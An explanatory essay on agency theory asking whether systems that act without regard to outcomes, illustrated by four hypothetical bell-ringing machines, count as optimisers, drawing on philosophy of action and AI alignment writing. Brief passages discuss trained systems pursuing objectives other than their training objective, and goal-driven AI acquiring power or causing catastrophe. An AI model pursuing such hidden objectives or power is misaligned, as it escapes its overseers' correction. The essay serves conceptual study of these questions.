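# Systems that act without aiming at outcomes, and whether they are optimisers

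## What does it mean to act without regard to outcomes?

A system acts without regard to outcomes when its behaviour depends on what an action is, not on what it brings about. Someone washing the dishes may hum because humming is pleasant, and would hum just as readily if the tune had no effect on anything. A witness may refuse to say something because it is a lie, whatever the jury would then decide. Economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence usually start from the opposite picture, in which an agent predicts the results of each possible action, ranks them, and takes the action with the best result.

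In moral philosophy, consequentialist theories judge an act by its consequences, while deontological theories judge it by whether it keeps to a duty or a prohibition. Researchers who study artificial agents use these words to describe how a system chooses, without judging whether the choice is right, so a burglar who plans carefully counts as a consequentialist. The distinction matters to them because much of the worry about powerful machines concerns systems that rank outcomes. It also affects what counts as an *optimiser*, which is roughly a system that selects or steers towards whatever scores high on some measure. Whether a system that ignores its own effects fits that description depends on how several other terms are defined.

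### Four machines at a bell rope

Suppose a machine stands by a rope that hangs from a bell. An *action* is what the machine itself does at one step, such as gripping the rope and pulling it down. The *outcome* is the resulting state of the world, such as a ringing bell or a frayed rope. A *history* is the sequence of states, observations and actions from start to finish. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "pull whenever the rope is within reach". A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or each history, with higher numbers for those the system prefers.

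Where an action ends and its outcome begins depends on how the action is described. "Ringing the bell" includes an outcome, the sound, while "pulling the rope" does not. Similarly, lying can count as an action because a person can lie without being believed, but deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief.

| Machine | What goes on inside it | What its pull responds to |
|---|---|---|
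| Reflex machine | A sensor detects the rope and fixed wiring drives the arm; the machine compares nothing | The presence of the rope |
| Act-by-act machine | It compares the movements open to it now and gives pulling the highest score | The movement itself |
| Lifetime machine | It estimates how many pulls each course of action would allow over its whole existence | The expected total of pulls |
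| Outcome machine | It estimates how likely each course of action is to make the bell sound | The expected sound |

On an ordinary day the rope is within reach, the bell works, nothing threatens the machines, and all four pull. A visitor who watched only their arms would see one behaviour. ("Wants" and "prefers", here and below, are shorthand for what a machine's scoring favours. They carry no claim that it feels anything.)

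Readers confuse the act-by-act machine with the lifetime machine more often than any other pair, since both "like pulling". The act-by-act machine would make a pull that snaps the rope for good, but the lifetime machine would not, because that pull would prevent all later ones. The same confusion has arisen over a robot that does nothing but twitch, an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, distinguishes this robot from one that maximises the probability of its twitching or wants to twitch for as long as possible. Shah agrees that a robot of that second sort would be dangerous. His own robot just twitches, which could describe either a reflex machine or an act-by-act machine, and the difference matters when deciding whether it is an optimiser.

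### A score on outcomes and a score on actions

The contrast has a compact formal version. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from a set of outcomes O and a set of policies. The environment supplies, for each policy π, a probability ρ(o | π) of reaching each outcome o. A reward function r: O → ℝ then attaches a real number to each outcome. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward:

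Σ ρ(o | π) r(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Because r takes only the outcome as its input, two policies that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities receive the same score, even if they consist of very different movements. Marklund and colleagues call this kind of objective consequentialist and contrast it with deontological objectives, which evaluate the agent's actions directly. They define deontological objectives only in words, but the natural counterpart is a score r(a) that takes the action a as its input and has no term for ρ.

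Suppose the rope has worn thin, so that pulling it sounds the bell six times in ten, while hitting the bell with a nearby hammer would sound it nine times in ten. Let r(o) be 1 if the bell sounds and 0 if it doesn't. Pulling then has an expected score of 0.6 and hammering 0.9, so the outcome machine uses the hammer. For the act-by-act machine, let r(a) be 1 for a pull and 0 for any other movement, so it pulls the rope. It uses neither probability in its calculation and would work just as well without any information about bells.

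An outcome in this scheme can be a whole trajectory of events, not just the final moment. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where the outcome is the trajectory of requests, incoming data and test logs that the agent will observe. A function r(o) over trajectories can reward the way events unfold. If the observations include the rope's movements, the function can even count pulls, and then it describes the lifetime machine fairly well. So we can't tell from the notation alone whether a system aims at outcomes.

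Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, draws the boundary elsewhere. He uses "consequentialism" only for preferences over future states of the world and groups everything else as "any other kind of preference". Under this definition the lifetime machine might not count as consequentialist, because a lifetime total of pulls is a fact about a history and perhaps not about any later state of the world. That would be an awkward result, since the machine will give up a pull today to get two tomorrow.

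### Properties of the action

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), offers a definition that handles the lifetime machine better. He defines a non-consequentialist motivation as one that directs an agent's decision to the properties of an action rather than those of its outcome. For example, an agent that accepts a prohibition on lying checks whether an action it is considering involves lying, and refrains if it does.

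He distinguishes such a prohibition on lying from the goal of a world with few lies, or of a life in which the agent itself tells few. An agent with the prohibition may refuse to lie now even though refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent trying to minimise its own lies would tell the one lie to avoid the five. The lifetime machine also acts to affect a total, its lifetime number of pulls, so it pursues an outcome, although that outcome consists of its own actions. Of the four machines, only the reflex machine and the act-by-act machine pull without regard to what follows. The reflex machine is a limiting case because the definition describes an agent's motivation, and the reflex machine has none.

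Carlsmith notes two complications. First, the agent in his example has to regard the honest answer as an action that does not itself involve lying, although five lies follow from it. If it counted the later lies as part of the present act, the prohibition would rule out the honest answer too. The verdict therefore depends on where the action ends, as it did with pulling and ringing. Second, an outcome can be phrased as a property of an action, such as "being the action that leads to the most paperclips". An agent that always chose by that property would be a thorough consequentialist, and Carlsmith sets such properties aside. A rough test for other properties is whether one could tell that an action has the property without forecasting its effects. One can easily tell that an action is a pull this way, but "reckless" is harder, because whether driving is reckless depends on what it is likely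 to cause.

How far ahead a system looks is a separate question from whether it aims at outcomes. An agent that wants staples within the next five minutes has, in Carlsmith's terms, a short-term consequentialist motivation, because it still ranks outcomes, though only near ones. The act-by-act machine also considers only the present, but it differs from an outcome machine with a very short horizon because it is indifferent to the bell, whereas the outcome machine would still act to make the bell sound immediately.

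### The robot that collected stamps

Even people who know the definitions confuse the two kinds of system. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote a parable about how this happens. Some naïve philosophers find a robot that, whenever they offer it a choice of trinkets, takes the option that leaves it with the most stamps. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it can soon trade them for stamps. The philosophers call it a stamp collector. Later they learn that the robot runs on a program that gets information about the world only through a few sensors and a model it builds from them. One of them concludes that the robot cannot be pursuing real stamps, because those are outside it, and must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory.

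Someone tests this idea by offering the robot either one stamp, or no stamp and ten points on its internal counter. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers respond that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must have a value of its own, which they call "stampyness". The tester offers a vastly larger increase, then offers to set the counter to its maximum, and the robot takes the stamp every time. The philosophers end up inventing a micro-stampyness that the robot receives at the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere. They started by describing a robot that ranks outcomes, and are now describing one that treats actions as ends.

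In Soares's own account, the program uses its sensors to build a model of the world, goes through the available actions, predicts how many stamps each would leave in the inventory, and outputs the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't need privileged access to the stamps, and it has no privileged access to its counter either, since both are parts of the physical world that its actions can affect. He also objects that micro-stampyness explains nothing. Saying that the robot takes an action because it ranks that action as good leaves open which actions it ranks as good, and why. At the end of the parable, the philosophers decide that humans maximise pleasure, and when a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they say she felt a burst of pleasure at the moment of choosing.

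The argument succeeds against these philosophers because they adjusted their hypothesis after each result, until no choice could have counted against it. It gives no reason to think that a robot that values actions is impossible. Soares allows that one could build a machine that maximises its internal counter. One could just as well build the act-by-act machine, by programming it to score movements and give pulling the highest score. The claim that this machine "ranks pulling above other movements" is informative, because it predicts that the machine will pull even when somebody has taken the bell away.

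People can also make the opposite mistake. A visitor who sees the act-by-act machine pull and hears the bell each morning may well conclude that the machine is there to ring the bell, and he will see nothing on an ordinary day that shows he is wrong.

### Kinds of system that pass over outcomes

"Non-consequentialist" is a negative label, and it covers systems with little else in common.

In *reflex and habit*, a stimulus triggers the movement without any comparison at the moment of action. Outcomes may still explain why the connection exists. For example, an engineer may have wired the reflex machine because she wanted a bell rung, and a person's habit of locking the door may have begun as a precaution. The behaviour is a reflex or a habit because those outcomes no longer play a part when it occurs.

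*Enjoyment of an action* involves comparing the available actions, so the system may not pull if it scores another action higher. The act-by-act machine is a clear example, and a child spinning on the spot may be another. Unlike with the reflex machine, one might suspect that the feeling is the real goal and the movement is a means to it.

*Rule-following* usually works as a filter. Carlsmith points out that an honest person makes sure her action is honest enough and then decides on other grounds, which can include outcomes, rather than searching for the most honest action available. An outcome machine with a rule against pulling the rope at night would try to make the bell ring by any means that worked during the day, and by any means except pulling the rope at night. Many real agents are presumably mixtures like this one, in which rules remove some of the options and the agent ranks the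 rest by their outcomes.

*Acting from a virtue* is more a matter of degree, since an action can be more or less kind or brave. Its relation to outcomes is also the most complicated. A kind person who sees children in danger will work hard and cleverly to save them. On Carlsmith's account, she does so because that is what being kind involves in that situation. She isn't saving them as a means to acting virtuously later, and their survival isn't the ultimate standard by which she chooses. Critics of virtue ethics find this a cold way to describe a rescuer, who ought to care about the children themselves. Carlsmith replies that the same detachment might be desirable in a machine, and he would like AI systems to follow instructions in roughly this way.

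Marklund and colleagues' example of a deontological objective is imitation, which means training an AI system to reproduce the actions that humans took. The score measures how closely the system's action matches the human's, not what the action achieved. If the human was pursuing a goal, though, the copy will tend to serve the same goal. For example, a machine that has learned to imitate a bell-ringer may pick up the hammer when the rope breaks, if the ringer used to do so. A trained system can therefore serve an end that its training objective does not measure. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about systems that engineers train on outcomes and then deploy with frozen parameters. These systems no longer explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, but some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did.

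These differences affect whether a system that acts without regard to outcomes is an optimiser. The act-by-act machine resembles one in that it selects the highest-scoring item from a list, but it does not steer the world towards any particular outcome. The reflex machine does not select anything. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system is an optimiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an earlier observation that any behaviour, even that of a creature twitching on the ground, is consistent with maximising some utility function.

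A system that acts without regard to outcomes may be dangerous in a different way from one that pursues them. Marklund and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that a capable enough agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to produce catastrophe. Carlsmith attributes the danger to long-term goals, which give a system reason to acquire power as a means of achieving them. A system that only checks its present action for some property has no such reason by default. But it can still cause harm, because a machine that decides whether to pull a bell rope without considering the consequences will pull it even if the bell is loose and someone is standing underneath.

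## Is enjoyment itself an outcome, and can any choice be described as pursuing one?

Someone could argue that a child who spins on the spot for fun is pursuing an outcome, even though the child seems to act without regard to what follows. Fun is a state of the child, and the spinning causes it. On this view, the child wants the feeling and uses the spinning to get it, much as the outcome machine uses the rope to get a ringing bell. If this holds for every case of enjoyment, people who say they do something "for its own sake" are mistaken about themselves.

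A broader objection leads to a similar conclusion without relying on pleasure. For any behaviour, one can construct a ranking of histories that puts that behaviour at the top, so every agent seems to be pursuing something. Unlike the claim about pleasure, which is about what moves people and can be challenged by evidence, the claim that such a ranking exists is a mathematical truth. The dispute is over how much follows from it.

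### Acting for pleasure and taking pleasure in acting

Suppose Ana and Ben both enjoy humming, but only Ana hums in order to feel better. She has had a bad morning, and humming usually cheers her up. Ben hums because he likes humming. Someone offers each of them a harmless pill that produces the same good mood without any humming. If the pill works faster, Ana has good reason to take it, because it is a better means to what she wants. Ben might not want the pill, or he might take it and go on humming.

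An engineer could build a machine for each case. She gives one machine a gauge that rises whenever the machine pulls the rope, and programs the machine to choose whichever movement will raise the gauge most. When she adds a button that raises the gauge further than a pull does, the machine presses the button instead of pulling the rope, because it was pulling only to raise the gauge. She then fits the same gauge to the act-by-act machine. The gauge still rises with each pull, but this machine doesn't use the reading in its scoring, so the button doesn't affect its choices.

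Ben would probably stop humming if he stopped enjoying it, so his pleasure is not as idle as that second gauge. But that doesn't make pleasure his purpose. A woman reading in bed stops when the light fails, and she was not reading in order to have light. The engineer could build this case too, with a machine that scores a pull at 1 if the last pull raised the gauge and at 0 otherwise. It would stop pulling once the gauge stuck, but it would never press the button instead.

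Even for people who pursue outcomes, feeling satisfied is different from achieving their aim. In the discussion below *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes describes Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest. She would emphatically refuse a machine that would make her believe she had saved it.

A defender of the pleasure theory can say that Ben wants the pleasure of actually humming, which no pill supplies. But if that pleasure can't exist without the humming, then "he hums for the pleasure of humming" predicts nothing beyond "he likes to hum". The philosophers in Soares's parable made the same retreat when they invented micro-stampyness. People do sometimes act for pleasure, and many cases are mixed. Ana may start humming to cheer herself up and carry on because she likes the tune.

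Aristotle drew a related distinction at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, between ends that are activities and ends that are products distinct from the activity, as a ship is the product of shipbuilding. His test in the *Metaphysics* is whether someone doing a thing has already done it. Someone who is seeing has already seen, so seeing is complete at every moment, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. In the tenth book of the *Ethics*, he argues that pleasure completes an activity as bloom completes people in the prime of youth, accompanying the activity rather than being a later product of it. He also thinks that people would want to see, remember and know even if no pleasure came of it, which would be odd if pleasure were always the purpose. But he sets aside the question of whether we choose life for the sake of pleasure or pleasure for the sake of life, because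 he finds the two too closely joined to separate.

A pull on a rope fails Aristotle's test, because a machine halfway through a pull has not yet pulled. Someone can still choose a pull for its own sake. People enjoy a walk to the station even though the walk is incomplete until they arrive.

### Jumping for joy

One widely held theory of action implies that Ben doesn't act at all, because he has no desire that things be a certain way. Michael Smith's *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) describes the Humean version, named after David Hume. On this version, an action is a bodily movement suitably caused by a desire that things be a certain way, together with a belief that the movement has some suitable chance of making them that way. Movements with other causes, such as a knee jerk under a doctor's hammer, merely happen to the agent.

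Rosalind Hursthouse challenged this kind of theory in "Arational Actions" (1991) with examples of people who, in the grip of an emotion, jump for joy, shout at objects in anger, tear their clothes in grief, or gouge the eyes out of a picture of someone they hate. Bloom, in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, lists Hursthouse's three conditions for an arational action: it is intentional, it is not done for a reason, and the agent would not have done it without the emotion. By "not for a reason", as *Emotional Actions Without Goals* explains, Hursthouse means that no true description of the form "she did it in order to…" shows what the agent saw in the action's favour. Completing the usual explanation would require inventing an absurd belief, for example that the person in the picture will feel the scissors.

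A Humean can answer that the woman who jumps for joy wants to jump, and believes that she will do so by bending her knees and pushing off. Scarantino and Nielsen reject the Humean defence in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015), arguing that belief–desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. Even if the defence works, it gives the pleasure theory little support, because it shows only that she wants to jump, not that she jumps to achieve some further result.

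Hursthouse's category is narrower than enjoyment. Ben is calm while he hums, so he doesn't meet her condition about emotion. Her examples also don't show that outcomes have no influence on such people, since a furious man may kick the door and spare the glass cabinet. But if she reads them correctly, people can act intentionally with no purpose beyond the act.

### Doing something and bringing it about

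"She wants to jump" can be rephrased as "she wants it to be the case that she jumps", which mentions a state of affairs. Many philosophers think this state of affairs is the real object of her desire, and that every desire has a state of affairs as its object. The philosopher Paul Hurley argues in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019) that these philosophers have confused two senses of "bringing about".

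In what he calls the deflationary sense, anyone who does anything brings it about that they do it, so going for a run makes it true that a run occurs. In the rationalising sense, a person brings about a state of affairs when their primary reason for acting is to promote it, as when someone donates to famine relief to prevent a famine. Every completed action brings something about in the deflationary sense, but it doesn't follow that any action does so in the rationalising sense. People often give other kinds of reasons. They break eggs because they are making an omelette, and make the omelette because they are preparing breakfast, so the reason for each action is a wider action. They also keep promises out of respect for the person they promised.

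Thomas Nagel treated performing an act, such as keeping a promise, as a "degenerate case" of promoting its occurrence. Hurley finds this puzzling, because keeping the promise then has to be both the state of affairs to bring about and the means of bringing it about. And if the state of affairs is what matters, other means could be more effective, since hypnosis or a drug might more reliably get someone to keep his promise. One could reply that a promise kept under hypnosis lacks the relevant value, because he has to keep it for the right reasons. But those reasons are respect and integrity, which are not reasons to promote anything, so anyone who gives this reply has abandoned the original view.

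The hypnosis case has a mechanical counterpart. Suppose a switch starts a winch that drags the machine's arm down with the rope in its grip, and the winch is more reliable than the arm's own motor. A machine that aims at the outcome where its arm pulls the rope will throw the switch. The act-by-act machine scores throwing a switch at 0, so it pulls the rope with its own motor.

Hurley accepts, for the sake of argument, that a proposition can capture any desire. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Talbot Brewer, he separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that a desire to keep a promise, for example, is fulfilled exactly when the proposition "I keep my promise" is true. The strong claim is that the real object of a desire is always a proposition. The weak claim covers only when the desire is fulfilled, so it is compatible with wanting simply to keep the promise.

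His argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't rule out every version of the opposing view. Much of his evidence is the way people ordinarily explain themselves, and a critic could call those explanations shallow. This evidence also helps little with the bell machines, which don't give reasons. The relevant question for them is whether the scoring takes a movement or a predicted state of affairs as its input.

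### Where the action stops

Hurley's distinction requires some prior idea of what the action is, but the same behaviour can be described in many ways. The machine sends a current to its motor, moves its arm, pulls the rope, rings the bell and wakes the village. On a common view in the philosophy of action, these are all descriptions of one action, and the later ones include more of its effects.

Even moving the arm is an effect of the current in the motor, since the arm won't move if the motor jams. A machine that scores pulls therefore relies on a small forecast that a given command will produce a pull. The engineer could remove this forecast only by scoring the commands themselves.

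Ordinary words for actions don't draw a consistent line between actions and outcomes. Anyone who follows a rule against killing has to estimate whether somebody will die, even though the rule seems to be about actions. In an example from Donald Davidson that Hurley discusses, a cook adds salt because he wants to improve the taste of the stew. Improving the taste is something the cook does, and it includes a result. Byrnes mentions the idea of going to a football game, which combines immediate actions, later actions, and expectations about what will happen during and after the game.

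The claim that a system ignores outcomes is therefore true or false only once we say where the system's action ends. If the action ends with the movement of the rope, the machine ignores outcomes provided it would choose the same movement whether the bell was working, muffled or missing. If the action ends at the motor, the same machine does depend on an outcome, because it selects a command that will move the rope and selects it for that reason. Both claims are true of the machine, since they place the end of its action at different points.

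### A utility function for every behaviour

Suppose that a bell machine runs for three steps, and at each step it can only pull (P) or wait (W). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. Take a machine that follows the schedule P, W, P in a world without chance events, and define a utility function over histories:

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that this machine's policy produces, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

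The machine scores 1 on U and no policy can score higher, so it maximises U. The recipe depends only on what the machine does, so it would work equally well for a machine that waits three times.

Where chance affects events, a policy can lead to several histories. Rohin Shah uses a version that scores each step separately, with U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy is the schedule P, W, P, which depends only on the time. A machine that follows it scores 3 over the three steps, one that pulls every time scores 2, and one that does W, P, W scores 0.

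Shah's twitching robot gets a perfect score from the function built to fit it. It would do so even if it broke down at noon, because the function could assign 1 to the history in which the robot twitches until noon and then stops. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe. Each one perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Because this function concerns consequences, even a paving stone counts as a maximiser when utility functions are required to be about outcomes.

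A description that fits every possible behaviour doesn't help predict which one will occur. Telling a visitor that the three-step machine maximises some utility function doesn't narrow down the eight sequences it could follow, because each sequence has a function of its own, and he would need to know the sequence already to pick the right function. By contrast, he can guess from a few mornings' observation that the machine wants the bell to sound. From that guess he can predict something he has never seen, that the machine will reach for the hammer when the rope wears thin, and he will know the guess was wrong if it doesn't.

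So the universal construction does not remove the difference between the machines. *Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that having a utility function does not imply having a goal, but argues that if it is a good idea for an observer to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that observer. A paving stone rarely meets this condition, because almost nobody gains anything by modelling it this way.

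### One lie now or five later

Moral philosophers call a similar move *consequentialising*. They take a theory that forbids certain acts even when they would have good results, and look for a ranking of outcomes that implies the same verdicts. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended such rankings.

Choosing a ranking takes some care, as an example from Carlsmith shows. In it, someone refuses to tell one lie even though this leads to five later ones. Suppose the refusal happens on Monday and the five lies on Tuesday. The table shows how many lies count under each ranking.

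| What the ranking minimises | Honest answer on Monday | Lie on Monday | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told by anyone | 5 | 1 | Lie |
| Lies told by this agent | 5 | 1 | Lie |
| Lies told by this agent on Monday | 0 | 1 | Give the honest answer |

Only the last ranking reproduces the refusal. It has to specify the time because all the lies in this case are the agent's own, and only their dates distinguish them. It has to specify the agent because, in a variant of the case, another person would lie on Monday unless this agent did. A ranking that counted everyone's Monday lies would then count one lie whichever choice the agent made, so it would no longer favour honesty, but the agent's prohibition would still forbid the lie.

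On Tuesday the agent needs a new ranking that counts Tuesday's lies. The history with the Monday lie now ranks higher, because it contains no lies on Tuesday and the other history contains five. The Monday and Tuesday rankings therefore put the same two histories in opposite orders.

Giving later lies less weight in a single lasting ranking does not avoid this. Suppose each lie told a day later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Tuesday's five lies then weigh 5γ against 1 for Monday's lie, and the agent refuses to lie as long as γ is below 0.2. With six lies on Tuesday, γ would have to be below 1/6. For any γ above 0, more than 1/γ lies on Tuesday are enough to make the agent lie on Monday. With γ = 0 the agent refuses however many lies will follow, but this is the ranking that counts only today's lies.

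The one other way out is to treat an earlier lie as worse than any number of later ones. That ranking could stay the same from day to day. An agent with that ranking would still make an effort on Monday to avoid lying on Tuesday, whenever it could do so without lying. An agent that merely refuses to lie need not make that effort, so the two would behave differently even though both refuse to lie in Carlsmith's case.

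Even if some ranking of outcomes matches every refusal, that may not show that the honest agent was pursuing an outcome. Those who consequentialise want to keep the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, so they let "best" mean best relative to the agent. Hurley thinks the attractive idea is instead that it is always permissible to do what it is best to do, which is not about outcomes. He also argues that if we stipulate that whatever act a theory requires has the best outcome, the verdict on the act determines the ranking, so the ranking can't explain the verdict. With that stipulation, even a Kantian theory on which only persons and wills have fundamental value would count as consequentialist. He grants that such rankings can still be useful for modelling and predicting choices.

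Campbell Brown's "Consequentialize This" (2011) argues that consequentialising has limits if consequentialism has a definite meaning. One of Brown's conditions is agent neutrality, which requires a single ranking of outcomes for all agents. The ranking that reproduces Carlsmith's refusal is relative to the agent, so it fails this condition. Whether the honest agent counts as a consequentialist therefore depends partly on how broadly the word is defined, and both sides can agree about what the agent will do.

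### The comfortable chair

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), the economist Amartya Sen includes the act of choosing in what an agent ranks. In his example, a guest at a garden party notices the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself, even though he would end up in the same chair either way. Sen calls the end state alone the *culmination outcome*, and the end state together with the process that led to it, including who chose, the *comprehensive outcome*. A ranking of seating arrangements alone can't capture the guest's preferences, but he can consistently rank comprehensive outcomes and choose the best available.

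Like the universal construction, Sen's approach makes the act part of what is ranked, but it is more informative because he adds one particular feature rather than the entire history. If the guest dislikes grabbing the best for himself, we can predict that he will accept the chair from the host and perhaps leave the last slice of cake. We can also describe the act-by-act machine as ranking comprehensive outcomes by whether its own present movement is a pull. This description is true, but it doesn't imply that the machine cares about the bell or about being able to pull tomorrow.

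### Future states and everything else

If an outcome can include the act that leads to it, we learn very little about a system by calling it "outcome-directed". Byrnes avoids this problem with a narrower definition that counts only preferences over future states of the world. These depend on the situation after a course of action has ended, typically long after, while other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes gives the example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another to swap back. If he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money, and economists would call him a victim of a "money pump". But he may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case the money buys him cheap entertainment.

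One commenter objected that preferences over histories are still preferences over consequences in the physical world, and are if anything the purest form of consequentialism. The commenter proposed a formal criterion. Let u be a function that scores policies, and let d(π) be the history that results from running policy π. The preference is consequentialist if there is some function v on histories such that

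u(π) = v(d(π)).

The lifetime machine easily meets this criterion, but so do too many other things. Byrnes points out that even a rule against turning left at this moment can be written as a ranking of histories, in which those with the left turn tie for last place and all others tie for first. The criterion does exclude preferences about the policy itself, such as wanting a particular number inside a neural network to be as high as possible.

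Byrnes and the commenter also discussed an agent that wiggles its arm in every situation, which Byrnes would not call consequentialist. The commenter replied that the term applies to a selection process more than to the agent it produces. A programmer who writes arm-wiggling code chooses it partly for its consequences. The code itself most likely doesn't search through alternatives, and if it doesn't, it makes no sense to ask whether its search is consequentialist. If it did search, it would probably rank actions by some easier method than simulating the world to see which ones produce a wiggle. Code without a search corresponds to the reflex machine, and code that ranks the movements directly corresponds to the act-by-act machine.

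Another commenter questioned the narrow definition because future states contain records of the past. In a world with a logbook that records every event, a preference about what the book will contain in the far future concerns a future state, but it can also be a preference about the whole history. Byrnes replies with two limiting cases. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will forge the entries, as one would expect of an agent that aims at a future state. If the book is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, the agent can get the entries it wants only by producing the history they describe. In that case he thinks it more helpful to say that the agent has a preference over histories, and to treat the book as a detail of the agent's design.

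Byrnes gives a similar answer to an argument from physics. Because the laws of physics are reversible in time, ranking states of the world at midnight on January 1, 2050 is equivalent to ranking histories up to that moment. A preference for telling the truth right now would then be equivalent to an extremely complicated preference about how atoms are arranged at that midnight. Byrnes considers this equivalence irrelevant, because an agent with such a preference would not look like it was pursuing a goal.

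He cares about how far a set of preferences leads to typically consequentialist behaviour, which is a matter of degree. An agent with preferences about the world in ten years would look like a goal-seeker even to someone who didn't know which future it preferred. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and gets new preferences after each interval, would look much less like one. An agent that cares only about what it is doing right now, as the act-by-act machine does, would not look like one at all.

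## Does a system that ignores its effects count as an optimiser?

An agent that evaluates only its present action is still an optimiser on some definitions. Depending on the definition, a system qualifies because it runs a search, reaches an improbable result, gets back on course after a disturbance, or has certain abilities to plan and adapt. The agent easily meets the definition based on search but fits most of the others poorly.

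### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by what happens inside it. The system must search through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function, and it must represent that function explicitly. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until the network performs well at some task. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the network. The trained network may also be an optimiser, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

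The act-by-act machine meets this definition. It searches through the movements open to it, and its program stores the function that scores them. The definition lists "possible outputs" among the things an optimiser can search through, and it doesn't require the score to depend on anything outside the machine. The lifetime machine and the outcome machine also qualify, since they search through courses of action. The reflex machine doesn't qualify, because it has no alternatives to compare and no score.

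The act-by-act machine's search is almost redundant, though, because its scores never change. An engineer could replace the comparison with a single instruction to pull whenever the rope is within reach. The machine would behave the same way whenever it had a rope to pull, but it would no longer be an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues accept this kind of result because they hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour.

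They are less sure that search is what matters for safety. In a footnote, they explain that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The act-by-act machine suggests that search isn't enough to create the problem they worry about. It searches and has a coherent objective, but that objective concerns only the movement of its own arm.

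### The bottle cap

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it would be odd to call it an optimiser. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) uses this example, which he credits to Abram Demski, against definitions that compare the world with and without a system. On such a definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap, so the cap would count as an optimiser. Filan's liver would also count as optimising his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money without it and it could hardly do anything else that would make him richer.

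A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though somebody optimised it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone or something optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, if anything. The reflex machine has a purpose but no goal. Its engineer may have tried a dozen linkages before finding one that rang the bell reliably, but the finished machine doesn't search through alternatives.

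The act-by-act machine's purpose differs from its goal. Its purpose is to make the bell ring, and the engineer chose its scores to achieve that, but its goal is to select pulls. If the bell cracks, the machine no longer serves its purpose, but it selects pulls as successfully as before.

Comparing the world with and without the system can also miss a real optimiser, as Filan shows in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose Filan is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts playing very badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, even though he is clearly trying to win.

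### Three bits

Another approach is to ignore the inside of the system and measure how improbable its result is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) does this with a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them. When the possible outcomes are finite in number and equally likely by default, the formula is:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of all possible outcomes)

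The result is in bits, and each halving of the fraction adds one bit.

Suppose a bell machine can make eight movements, all equally likely if it moves at random, and only one is a pull. Yudkowsky ranks outcomes, but the same arithmetic works if we rank movements instead. If a pull ranks above everything else, one movement in eight is at least as good as a pull, so the act-by-act machine achieves −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of selection among its actions. On an ordinary day, only a pull sounds the bell, so the machine also scores 3 bits on "the bell sounds", as do the other three machines.

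Suppose the engineer disconnects the rope from the bell and connects a pedal instead. Pressing the pedal is another of the eight movements. Once the outcome machine has learned of the change, it presses the pedal and again scores 3 bits on "the bell sounds". The act-by-act machine still pulls the rope, and the bell stays silent. All eight movements lead to something at least as good as silence, so it scores −log₂(8/8) = 0 bits on "the bell sounds". It still scores 3 bits on the ranking of movements. The reflex machine and the lifetime machine also keep pulling the rope and get the same scores.

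We need more than one step to distinguish the lifetime machine from the act-by-act machine. Suppose each machine has three steps and a frayed rope, which snaps on the first pull unless the machine has used an earlier step to mend it. Mending is one of the eight movements, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, which we rank by how many pulls they achieve. The lifetime machine mends the rope and then pulls twice. No other sequence achieves two pulls, so it scores −log₂(1/512) = 9 bits. The act-by-act machine pulls immediately and snaps the rope. Of the 512 sequences, 169 achieve at least one pull, so it scores only about 1.6 bits.

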